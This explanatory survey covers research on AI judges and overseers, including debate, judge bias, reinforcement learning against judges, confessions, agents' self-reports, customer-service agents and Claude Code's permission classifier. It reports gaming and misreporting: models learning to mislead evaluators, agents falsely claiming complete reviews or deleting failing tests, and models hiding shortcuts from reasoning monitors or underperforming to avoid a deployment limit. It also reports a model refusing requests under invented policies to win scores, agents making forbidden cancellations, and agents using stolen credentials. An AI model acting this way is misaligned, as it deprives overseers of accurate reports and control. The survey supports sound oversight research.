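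In the other experiment, 106 freelancers received GPT-4's answer to each of 48 questions and had about 20 minutes to research it online. The researchers told them the model was usually but not always right. Half also received a list, written by GPT-4, of points to check. The two groups were 73% and 74% accurate, about the same as the model. Ten people who researched the questions without AI help scored 73%.

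Research made the freelancers more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. Participants quoted in the published version, *Confirmation Bias* (2026), said they concluded that the model was right because they had found nothing that contradicted it. Their reasoning resembles that of the AI judges that treated "no replacement recorded" as evidence that no replacement existed. Finding no contradiction is evidence that an answer is right only to the extent that the search would have exposed a wrong one. Suppose someone is 75% sure of an answer and her research exposes 40% of wrong answers. Finding nothing should raise her confidence to 83%. But because she would sometimes find the error, her average confidence in wrong answers should fall to about 50%, whereas the freelancers' confidence in wrong answers rose.

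The list of points to check did not improve accuracy, and in the first group of recruits it slightly reduced it. For the questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggested checks would lead a non-expert towards the right answer. These experiments used simple methods and old models. They did not test a full debate, in which an opponent might have told people exactly where the answer was wrong.

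### A flaw that neither side can find

Some arguments, called *obfuscated arguments*, contain an error that even an honest and capable opponent cannot point to. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) uses the difficulty of factoring large numbers to illustrate the problem.

Suppose a dishonest debater claims that an enormous number has no divisors other than 1 and itself. It splits the possible divisors into a million ranges and states, for each range, that it contains no divisor. A quick test can show that the number does have a divisor, so both debaters know that at least one of the million statements is false. The honest debater would have to find a divisor to say which one. No known method can do that in a reasonable time for a large enough number, so if the rules require the honest debater to name a false statement, it can only guess.

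An opponent may fail to expose a lie even when it wants to. If the argument for the lie is long and the opponent cannot say where it fails, the judge sees what it would see if the argument were sound. For example, the argument might be a scientific case made of thousands of small steps, with no quick test to reveal that something was wrong.

In *prover-estimator debate*, the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, breaks the claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true, which the prover can challenge as too high or too low. In the example, the estimator could give each range about a one-in-a-million chance of containing a divisor. These small chances add up, so its estimates can still leave the main claim in doubt. To show that a particular estimate is badly wrong, the prover would have to find a divisor,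 which it can't do either.

Brown-Cohen and his co-authors prove that an honest debater can win under this scheme with about as much computing power as its opponent. The proof assumes that the argument is *stable*, meaning that tiny errors in the probabilities do not change its conclusion. An argument that fails if any one of a million steps is wrong is not stable, so honest debaters would need to find stable arguments for true claims, and these may not exist for every true claim. An earlier proposal, *doubly-efficient debate*, limits the computation that the honest side needs even against an opponent with vastly more computing power, but it does not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. These are mathematical results about ideal debaters, and the experiments with language models described here did not test them.

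### Better discrimination or a harsher judge

In the study by Elasky and colleagues, the three judges that gained from debate became much better at telling right solutions from wrong ones, rather than just rejecting more of everything. Between consultancy and debate, d′, which measures this ability, rose from 1.4 to 2.1 for Qwen3.5-35B, from 2.2 to 3.2 for Gemini 3 Flash (counting its lack of false rejections as half an error) and from 1.2 to 2.3 for Opus 4.5. Their c moved towards zero by less than 0.4 but stayed negative, which means they still leaned towards approval. Their critics also leaned towards approval, and approved wrong solutions more often than they objected to right ones.

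One-sided material tends to move the cutoff instead. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), 14 judges that can read both images and text saw answers with or without a plausible explanation supporting them. The explanations moved the average c by about 0.4 towards approval, with no clear change in d′. The judges' rejection rate fell by about 13 points for wrong answers and 11 points for right ones. Their overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so anyone who looked only at accuracy would have missed the change.

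Material that draws attention to possible faults can make AI judges reject correct claims. Chen and colleagues gave AI overseers recommendations with increasingly detailed records of how someone had supposedly checked them. One Qwen model rejected 58% of the correct recommendations with no record and 96% with the most detailed record, which contained a flawed check. Its c rose from about +1.3 to +2.1, but its discrimination did not collapse. Two Claude Opus models changed much less.

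The results for arguments on both sides are mixed. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, reading both arguments made people less inclined to move towards the model's answer. The researchers expected this effect to be larger when the model was wrong than when it was right, but found no significant difference. That looks more like a general loss of trust than better judgment. However, the readers also caught more of the model's errors, with no clear loss of accuracy when it was right.

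Whether the critic is allowed to agree with an answer probably matters a great deal. If it has to object to every answer, the judge learns nothing from the fact that it objected, and only the content of the objection can help. If the judge can test that content, as in the tree example, it can get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Otherwise, a persuasive objection can only make it reject more answers, whether they are right or wrong.

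A judge may correctly reject a claim without understanding what is wrong with it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) note in *FindTheFlaws* that most studies of scalable oversight check whether the judge reached the right verdict, but few check whether it found the real error. Their collection of expert-marked solutions includes arguments that are right that a program is faulty but wrong about which part is at fault. A judge persuaded by such an argument would count as a success in most of the experiments above.

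## What happens when models are trained or revised on unchecked approvals

A judge's verdicts often decide what a model learns from. In the simplest arrangement, a company has a model write many candidate answers, keeps the ones a judge approves and trains the model on those. How much the filter helps depends on the ratio of the judge's two approval rates:

odds of validity after = odds before × TPR / (1 − TNR).

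The table applies this to a pool in which half the candidates are valid. The first judge has the same rates as the typical judge of student feedback. The next two are as good as the first at telling valid answers from invalid ones but use higher cutoffs, and the fourth is better at telling them apart.

| Judge | Valid approved | Invalid approved | Share of pool kept | Valid among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
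| Lenient | 96% | 75% | 86% | 56% |
| Same d′, no lean | 70% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Same d′, very strict | 25% | 4% | 15% | 86% |
| Higher d′ | 96% | 25% | 61% | 79% |

The lenient judge barely improves the pool. For a blind judge with no clues, the ratio is 1, so filtering doesn't improve the pool.

Strict judging has little downside here, because replacing a wrongly rejected answer only takes more computing time, whereas a wrongly approved answer trains the model to imitate it. The very strict judge has to read about six times as many candidates as the lenient one for each answer it keeps, and it may keep mostly easy cases, but wrongly approved answers make up a far smaller share of its training set.

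Filtering again may not help. Suppose the lenient judge always catches the same obvious quarter of invalid answers and misses the rest. After one round, the only invalid answers left in the training set are the kind the judge misses. A model that imitates this set will make the same kinds of mistakes, and the judge will catch none of them in the next round. Real judges are less consistent, but all fourteen judges of student feedback missed more than a quarter of the invalid comments.

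### Why training goes further than filtering

A filter selects from what a model already writes. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and shifts towards those that score well, also changes what it writes. A model can raise its approval rate by being right more often or by making its wrong answers more convincing. The formula for the share approved shows how much each is worth. One extra percentage point of valid answers raises approval by

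TPR − (1 − TNR)

points, which is 0.21 for the lenient judge. One extra point on the judge's false approval rate raises approval by 1 − g, where g is the share of answers that are valid. On a hard task with g at 10%, that is 0.9 points.

When a judge approves 75% of wrong answers, a model that improves from 10% valid answers to 50% raises its approval rate only from 77% to 86%. If the model stays at 10% but learns to write wrong answers that the judge approves 90% of the time, its approval rate reaches 91%. Learning to write valid answers is also usually harder than learning to get wrong ones approved. A blind judge approves valid and wrong answers at the same rate, so the model gains nothing by being right and can raise its approval rate only through whatever else affects the verdict. A confident tone is one candidate, since many reward models penalise hedging.

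### A 2024 experiment with human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chatbots on human preferences.) They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programs, they rewarded those that passed the problem's two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

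The researchers then asked 35 freelancers and 10 students to check outputs from before and after training. The freelancers could read the passage and had three minutes per question. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after | Evaluators' error rate, before | Evaluators' error rate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
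| Questions, verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Training hardly changed how often the models were right. On programs, total approval rose by 14.3 points and the error rate by 14.4, so nearly all the extra approvals must have gone to wrong programs.

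The student evaluators checked the trained model's programs at least as carefully as the earlier model's, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests. But the trained model's wrong programs often passed every test that a student wrote, and they were harder to read. In one case, the trained model's program passed all the student's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the student's first test. On the reading questions, the trained model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less.

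When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. So the problem came from rewarding something other than correctness, rather than from reinforcement learning itself. The models had about seven billion parameters and are now very old. The evaluators could have checked more with more time, so their checking was limited by the time they had rather than by missing evidence.

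### Training against AI judges

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested AI judges in the same role. They treated a strong model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality and had it score answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores, then used those judges to train three other models. Some judges scored answers immediately, and others reasoned first.

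Models trained using the judges that didn't reason got steadily higher scores from their own judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b began to fall. An ordinary test of the judges on a fixed set of answers would have given little warning of this, because the judges that reasoned agreed with gpt-oss-120b only slightly more than the others did.

Models trained on the judges that reasoned scored very well with gpt-oss-120b too. But when Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and add an assessment saying that the refusal was appropriate. This also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. On the creative writing part of a public benchmark that GPT-4.1 judges, the model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time and ranked above much stronger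 models. Liu and colleagues had already added a rule to the judges' prompt to guard against answers written to win high scores.

These results are evidence against relying on better judges alone. A small model found a weakness that two stronger judges shared, even though both could identify the answer as a refusal. But the experiment used an AI judge as its standard of quality, so it can't show how the models' truthfulness changed. It also tested general helpfulness, which has no answer key.

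Training on unchecked approvals also undermines the corrections for a judge's approval rate. These corrections depend on the judge's error rates staying fixed, but the training rewards the model for raising one of them, the rate at which the judge approves false claims.

### When a model revises its work to satisfy a judge

In some systems, a judge lists the faults in a model's answer, and the model then revises it. Kumar and colleagues tested one round of this on 1,080 responses to IFEval instructions, which contained 1,664 requirements that a program could check. A blind judge saw only the response, and an informed judge also saw the instruction. For comparison, the model sometimes received only a request to revise, and sometimes an accurate list of the requirements it had missed. They repeated the test on factual questions, where the blind judge saw the question but not the source, and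 on school arithmetic, where it saw only the solution.

| Feedback | Requirements met | Factual answers correct | Arithmetic solutions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Blind judge | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Informed judge | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Only "revise" | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| True list of faults | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On the IFEval instructions, the harm came from the blind judge's false complaints rather than its false approvals. The model fixed 90 missed requirements after the judge's feedback and 98 after the bare request, so the judge's failure to flag real faults made little difference. But the model broke 331 requirements it had already met after the judge's feedback, compared with 56 after the bare request. The judge had wrongly flagged 185 of the 331, and the model broke the other 146 while making unrelated edits.

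The more harmful error is therefore false approval in filtering and false rejection in revision. In filtering, a false rejection discards a usable answer, while a false approval contaminates the training set. In revision, a false approval leaves the answer unchanged, while a false rejection can lead to a good answer being made worse. A judge that tends to reject answers may suit filtering but do harm in revision.

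More rounds of blind feedback made the responses worse. On a subset of 300 responses, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 73% after one round and to 68% after three. Acting only on the judge's most severe complaint reduced the loss by about 60%.

A completely blind judge is unusual in practice, so Kumar and colleagues also tried showing the judge the user's request without its detailed requirements, as if the company had put those in separate instructions. The share of requirements met still fell by 8 points. On factual questions, the blind judge's feedback did no measurably worse than the bare request.

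A bare request is not always a safe alternative. In the arithmetic results, it led the model to change 69 of 265 correct solutions to incorrect ones. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model can reread an instruction to check whether it has followed it, but has no new information for checking a finished sum, so it treats the request as a sign that something is wrong.

Judges that saw the task didn't always give useful feedback either. Feedback from the informed judge in the table, a Gemini model, slightly lowered arithmetic scores. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was the judge instead, its informed feedback raised scores by about 7 points on instructions, 16 on factual questions and 6 on arithmetic, while its blind feedback lowered all three.

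### Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning

Training can also remove the evidence that a monitor relies on. A model penalised for mentioning a shortcut in its written reasoning can avoid the penalty by not taking the shortcut or by taking it without mentioning it.

When Google released Gemini 4 Argon, it described a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts had reached the model's written reasoning (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the company's approach.

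The 61% counts words, so it overstates the drop in open admissions. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26% as the telltale features, every 100 shortcuts at the start would become 126 by the end. The number the model mentioned would fall only from about 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention would rise from about 11 to 46. A monitor that relied on the reasoning could have caught at most 89% of the shortcuts at the start and 64% at the end. Someone who tracked only the vocabulary would have thought that the model was cheating much less.

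In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The affected run was not part of any production model's training, and a single pair of runs can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. Cheng notes that Gemini models have more control over what they write in their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, so the effect might be weaker in other companies' models.

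### Rewarding honest self-reports separately

Companies could train reward models to recognise false success, or they could give the model being trained a reason to admit it. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's work on the second idea. After answering, the model writes a *confession*, which covers what a good answer should have done, whether its own answer did so, and any doubts or judgment calls. A judge scores the confession only for honesty, and the score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated can keep the reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it.

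The judge of confessions can be fooled as well. Barak and colleagues argue that honesty will still usually pay, because an admission is easy to write and easy to check. Take a programming task on which an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the judge. Training then favours the trick. In the confession, the model can try to fool the judge again, with another 50% chance, or show how the trick worked. If the judge accepts that explanation more than half the time, training favours the admission. In general, the model should learn to confess when

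P(judge accepts a true admission) > P(judge accepts a false denial).

One experiment used a judge that was bad at counting. In one task, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences whether or not the number was right, and the judge became worse at noticing failures. The same judge also scored the model's confessions, which became more accurate throughout training, until they were right about such failures nearly 100% of the time.

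In later tests on other kinds of misbehaviour, training made models more likely to say outright that their own actions had caused them to fail an objective. Training had little effect when the models had behaved well. Models were less likely to confess when they had failed through confusion than when they had misbehaved on purpose, which is a serious limitation when a model believes a false claim.

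Confessions might also help where written reasoning has become uninformative, since they worked even for models that wrote no reasoning. They are not yet a full substitute, because in many of OpenAI's tests a monitor did worse with the confession than with the written reasoning. However, Barak and colleagues point out that some of those tests checked whether a hint had influenced the model, not whether the model had done anything wrong.

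*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes earlier work that taught models to admit mistakes on simple factual questions, after which they also admitted to hidden objectives. It warns that training a model to confess could in theory make it worse at its main task, because confessing and the main task use the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Its own method keeps the honest behaviour in a small set of extra weights that are switched off while the model does its ordinary work.

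### What a model might leave out of a confession

Critics object that a model may learn to confess only what the judge could have found. A judge can easily check an admission, but a claim to have done nothing wrong is as hard to check as the answer itself. If a model has tampered with a measurement in a way that nobody would notice, the judge will accept its denial almost every time.

The word-counting test can't resolve this objection, because anyone can count the words in a sentence once the model has pointed out that the number is wrong, which gave honesty an unusually large advantage. A test of deliberate underperformance gives some reason for concern. Models were told in the prompt that the company would not deploy a model that scored above 50%. After confession training, they more often admitted submitting wrong answers while omitting that they had done so to stay under the limit. Barak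 and colleagues consider most of these cases borderline, but the omitted motive is much harder to check than a wrong answer.

Subtle tampering may also be hard to explain. Suppose the judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing the tampering on its own, and a 5% chance of misunderstanding an honest account of it and marking that account inaccurate. A model that admits only to a minor fault then gets the reward 99.9% of the time, while one that tells the whole truth gets it 95% of the time, so training would favour the partial confession.

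A bonus for serious admissions could reverse this, and in the example about 5% of the ordinary reward would be enough. If the judge understood the explanation only one time in five, the bonus would have to be about four times the ordinary reward. A bonus that large might teach a model to invent misdeeds that the judge can't disprove, much as Rosu and Wang's auditor learned to make up alarming findings when they rewarded it for alarm.

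Developers could instead plant ways to cheat in the training tasks, so that they would know what an honest confession should contain even when the judge could not have found the cheating unaided. This would work only if honesty about planted cases carried over to unplanned ones, and a capable model might recognise which were planted. Developers also can't plant kinds of cheating they haven't thought of. Barak and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit, that a model may honestly answer everything the confession asks and still not reveal a problem nobody knew to ask about.

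## Whether overseers believe agents' reports of their own work

Someone who judges a chatbot's answer can at least read the whole answer. An agent may work for hours and then report in a single page that it read every file, that a website accepted the order and that all the tests pass. The overseer saw none of this, and the agent that wrote the report may have skipped some of the work. A log of the run usually exists, but it can be hundreds of times longer than the report, and few people who ask for a report also want to read the log.

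### How often the reports are false

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review collections of files. One task was to decide whether a payments service was ready for release, and another was to check mathematical proofs. All the files fitted within the amount of text each model could handle at once. They also prompted the agents to explain how they had scoped their reviews, so an agent that skipped some files only had to say so.

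The researchers then compared each report with the log. They counted a file as opened if the agent had seen at least one line that appeared in no other file. Even by this generous standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In the reports from these incomplete runs, agents falsely claimed a complete review 52.8% of the time, did not mention the unopened files 27.5% of the time, and admitted the gap 19.6% of the time. The false claims are examples of *overclaiming*, which means reporting work that the agent's own log shows it did not do. The table shows six of the models, with 100 runs each.

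| Model | Incomplete runs | Admitted the gap | Did not mention it | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 35% | 13% | 52% |

A report that admits no gap is therefore poor evidence that the agent opened every file. If agents that opened every file never mention a gap, such a report is only 1 / 0.804, or about 1.24, times as likely after a complete review as after an incomplete one. By Bayes' rule, it raises the chance of a complete review from 32% to 37%, so an overseer who took every such report to mean the review was complete would be wrong about 63% of the time.

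Agents that skipped files missed more of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in each collection. Those that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Those that admitted a gap missed 76.8%, but they had warned their readers that the review was incomplete.

Handing parts of the work to other agents did not make the reports more honest. In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited such delegation. Agents that had to delegate opened more files, but when their reviews were still incomplete, 83% to 100% of their reports failed to disclose it, depending on the model. Delegation also leaves the reader relying on one agent's report of what other agents reported. Anthropic acknowledges in its Opus 5 documentation, which the researchers cite, that the model can pass on subagents'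 claims without verifying them.

These rates don't describe agents' work in general. The researchers used large collections and spread the defects over several files, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce overclaiming. They also tested only five tasks.

A narrower kind of misconduct was much rarer in records of ordinary use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied about 8,600 real coding sessions for Transluce, which makes software for analysing agents' behaviour. A language model searched the records for *overselling*, in which an agent makes its work sound more complete or better tested than it is. It found severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions from a public collection and 0.1% of Transluce's own. In one session, an agent that was supposed to convert a set of tests deleted one it could not get to work, then announced that it had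 converted the tests.

"Severe" here means the behaviour was blatant and persistent or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going straight into a live product. The 1.8% leaves out milder cases, which probably include many reports like those in the file reviews. Zhang also designed the search to avoid false alarms among severe cases, so it may have missed some real ones. The large gap between the two collections suggests that the rate depends heavily on who uses the agents and for what.

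A smaller check shows how hard it can be to establish that a report is false. In *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, Lei and Lei (2026) looked up ten repairs that a coordinating agent had announced on an online platform, and could not confirm four of them at the place the announcement named. The code for two of the four was in a different file, and the code for a third was in a folder the search didn't cover. Lei and Lei later found the code for the fourth and could not reproduce their own negative verdict. So the check doesn't clearly establish that any repair was missing, and it is better evidence that reports misstate where work is than that they describe work that was never done. Lei and Lei also run the platform, and one of them operates the coordinating agent.

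### Twenty-seven judges of computer-use agents

In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge notices false reports from agents that operate websites, phones and desktop computers by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. They collected 1,019 runs by agents from four model families. Three people independently read each run in full and decided whether the agent had done what it was asked, and two senior reviewers settled the disagreements. The final labels were 440 successes and 579 failures.

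Twenty-seven models then judged the runs. Each saw the agent's stated reasoning, its actions and the last five screenshots, and had to answer "success" or "fail". The most accurate judge, Claude Opus 4.8, judged 89.7% of the runs correctly.

Across all the judges, false approvals outnumbered false rejections three to one, and for the strongest judges about two to one. These ratios slightly overstate the bias towards approval because there were more failed runs than successful ones. A judge with equal error rates on both would still make about 1.3 false approvals for every false rejection. Opus 4.8 showed almost no bias, approving 11.1% of the failed runs and rejecting 8.9% of the successful ones. It was mainly the weaker and cheaper judges that were strongly biased towards approval.

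Sun and colleagues also compiled a set of 284 hard runs, mostly ones on which the human readers had disagreed. Many of the failed runs in this set end with the agent declaring success. The table gives approval rates for six judges, with d′ and c for the hard runs.

| Judge | All runs: successes approved | All runs: failures approved | Hard runs: successes approved | Hard runs: failures approved | d′ | c |
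|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 11.1% | 69.8% | 30.3% | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.8% | 12.2% | 66.3% | 32.3% | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5% | 19.7% | 90.7% | 54.5% | 1.2 | −0.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 12.8% | 47.7% | 35.4% | 0.3 | +0.2 |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 31.0% | 90.7% | 82.8% | 0.4 | −1.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8% | 53.7% | 98.8% | 98.5% | 0.1 | −2.2 |

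Opus 4.8 was the most accurate judge on the hard runs, at 69.7%. A judge that rejected every run would have scored the same, because about 70% of these runs had failed. The average judge scored 52%.

Accuracy on this set is misleading for some judges. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right only 59.2% of the time, but it told successes from failures about as well as Opus did. It lost ten points of accuracy because it approves readily and most of the hard runs were failures. Haiku leaned slightly toward rejecting runs and was much worse at telling successes from failures. Results on the hard set also don't show how often judges go wrong in practice, because the researchers selected runs that had confused people and deliberately included more failures.

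Changing how the judges were run helped little. Extra reasoning improved the weak judges but hardly changed the strong ones, and a majority vote of the top three beat the best single judge by about one point. At least one judge in the pool gave the right verdict on 99% of the runs, but that is only useful if one knows which judge to believe. A pool containing one judge that approves everything and one that rejects everything would reach 100%.

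### Whether judges read the agent's text or the screen

To find out what the verdicts depended on, Sun and colleagues removed or changed parts of the input.

| Change to what the judge saw | Verdicts that changed | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Different selection of screenshots | 5–7% | under 0.5 points |
| No stated reasoning, actions kept | 11.6% | 1.8 points |
| No reasoning and no actions | 22.7% | 7.2 points |

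Rerunning a judge on the same input changed 6% to 9% of verdicts, because its output is partly random. Swapping screenshots therefore made no more difference than chance, but removing the text made a large difference. Sun and colleagues conclude that judges rely far more on the agent's narrative than on the screen, and that this is why a confident claim of success can fool them. This fits the results on the hard runs, where judges least often caught the types of failure that they could recognise only by reading the screen correctly.

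The experiment supports the conclusion less firmly than it may seem. Judges always had some screenshots, so it compares removing all of the text with removing a few of the screenshots. The text also includes the agent's actions, such as what it typed into a form, which are evidence of what happened. When the judges lost only the stated reasoning, half as many verdicts changed and accuracy fell by less than two points. Since accuracy fell, the reasoning must have helped the judges more often than it misled them. The researchers did not try removing only the agent's closing claim of success, which would be a more direct test.

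### What training on false successes achieved

Reliable judges are expensive. Judging all 1,019 runs a single time cost about $100 with Opus 4.8 and $45 with GPT-5.5, and a modest round of reinforcement learning needs around 51,000 verdicts. Sun and colleagues therefore trained two small judges. They had several strong judges rule on many other runs and kept the nearly 100,000 on which almost all the judges agreed. They trained the small judges on these, then trained them further on runs in which the agent appeared to succeed but had failed.

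The smaller of the two, with nine billion parameters, changed a great deal:

| Nine-billion-parameter judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| All runs: failures rejected | 59.9% | 86.0% |
| All runs: successes approved | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| Hard runs: failures rejected | 14.1% | 57.6% |
| Hard runs: successes approved | 97.7% | 66.3% |

The training mostly changed the judge's leaning. On the full set, c moved from about −1.0 to zero, while d′ fell from about 2.5 to 2.2. The judge became no better at telling successes from failures, and may have become slightly worse. Sun and colleagues describe the effect similarly in their tests on three older benchmarks, where the judge caught more failures but recognised somewhat fewer successes.

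Removing the lean is still valuable when the verdicts will train another model. Before training, the judge approved a successful run about 2.5 times as readily as a failed one, and afterwards about 6 times as readily, so the runs it approves make a much cleaner training set. Judging the full set costs only $1.36. One risk is that a false success could fool all the strong judges and enter the training data labelled as a success, because the researchers chose examples on which those judges agreed.

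### Forbidden changes in a customer-service test

An agent's mistakes matter most when it changes something. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) studied agents that answer simulated customers of an airline and a shop and can change their bookings and orders. In one conversation, a customer asks for a cancellation that the airline's policy forbids. The agent cancels the reservation anyway, the conversation ends politely, and the judge approves.

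Im ran 2,160 such conversations, and two people labelled 120 of them without seeing any judge's verdict. They confirmed 11 in which the agent had made a database change it should have refused. Three models judged the labelled conversations, with and without the company's policy. Im compared the models with a rule that involves no model and flags a conversation if the task called for a database change and the log shows none, or the reverse.

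| Overseer | Forbidden changes approved (of 11) | Fully correct conversations rejected (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 |

The judges could see the agent's database commands as well as its messages, so they did not have to rely only on the agent's word. Without the policy, however, they had no sure way of knowing that a cancellation was forbidden. When the two older models got the policy, they approved as many forbidden changes as before, or one more. GPT-5.6 Sol did use the policy, but became so strict that it also rejected most of the correct conversations. The missing policy was therefore only part of the problem, because none of the three models applied it well when they had it.

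The rule was bound to catch all 11 forbidden changes, because Im counted a change as forbidden only if the benchmark expected no change, which is exactly what the rule tests. A fairer comparison uses all 53 conversations in which the human labellers thought the agent had made the wrong decision about changing the database. The rule caught 24 of these and Sol without the policy caught 34. Most of those the rule missed involved a change that the task did call for, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time. Im did not test the rule and a judge together, although they seem to have different weaknesses.

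The same study includes a case where missing evidence led to rejection. Im also tried a monitor that reviewed each change before the agent made it. To save space, the software gave this monitor only the first 800 characters of each recent message. In one conversation, a customer asked for a legitimate change to an order that had not yet shipped. The order's status appeared at character 950, so the monitor did not receive it. The monitor rejected the change five times, mostly because it found nothing in the conversation confirming the status, and the software then ended the conversation. In another conversation, the shortened record omitted the step where the customer proved her identity, and the monitor objected that she had not proved it.

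The judges assessed whether a finished conversation had gone well, and they mostly approved. The monitor checked whether there was evidence for a particular step. In some rejections, it treated evidence missing from its own input as evidence that didn't exist. Im traced only two of these rejections in detail, so we don't know how common they were. Overall, the monitor and the safeguards built on it did not significantly reduce forbidden changes.

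### An investigation that relied on AI analysts

Sometimes the overseer is itself an agent whose work nobody can fully check. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying an incident in which hundreds of the company's agents had attacked the website Hugging Face. They had about 1,300 very long records of agents' runs and more than 70,000 messages and files, far too much to read in full, so they had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis.

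The analysts produced well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and did not always highlight the most important findings. The researchers checked what they could, but short extracts usually made little sense without much of the surrounding record. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of records.

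METR also found that the analysts often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change under a harmless description, and the analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked a second analyst to review the episode, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too serious, since other agents had approved it.

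As with the lenient OSReward judges, the overseer adopted the account of the agent it was overseeing. METR was reporting its experience, though, and did not count how often this happened. It saw no sign that the analysts had lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed. A small share of the agents in the incident ran on the same model as the analysts, so those agents and the analysts may also have shared habits of judgment. METR believes that a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but says the investigation would have been infeasible in the time available without AI help.

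### Showing the overseer actions and states

One remedy is to keep the agent's account of its work from the overseer. Anthropic does this with Claude Code's permission classifier, according to its article *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but nothing the agent writes about its own work, so that the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. Anthropic also withholds the results of the commands, mainly because a web page or file might contain hostile instructions.

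Anthropic tested the classifier with other inputs. When it also received the agent's messages and the results, it did worse on a test set of actions that went beyond what users had asked for. With only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked actions users had clearly requested.

This need not contradict the OSReward experiment, in which judges did worse without the agent's text. Those judges lost most of their accuracy when the actions were removed, and Anthropic's classifier keeps the actions. The two overseers also answer different questions. The classifier decides whether a user permitted an action such as a deletion, which depends on what the user wrote and what the command does. The OSReward judges decide whether an agent did a task correctly, such as filling in a form. That depends on what happened afterwards, which the agent's notes may help a judge follow.

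The classifier works in two stages. A quick check flags anything suspicious, and a slower one, which reasons before answering, reviews what the quick check flagged. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees and 52 real cases of an agent overstepping, the figures were:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overstepping actions allowed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 2.9 | +0.1 |
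| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 3.6 | −0.8 |

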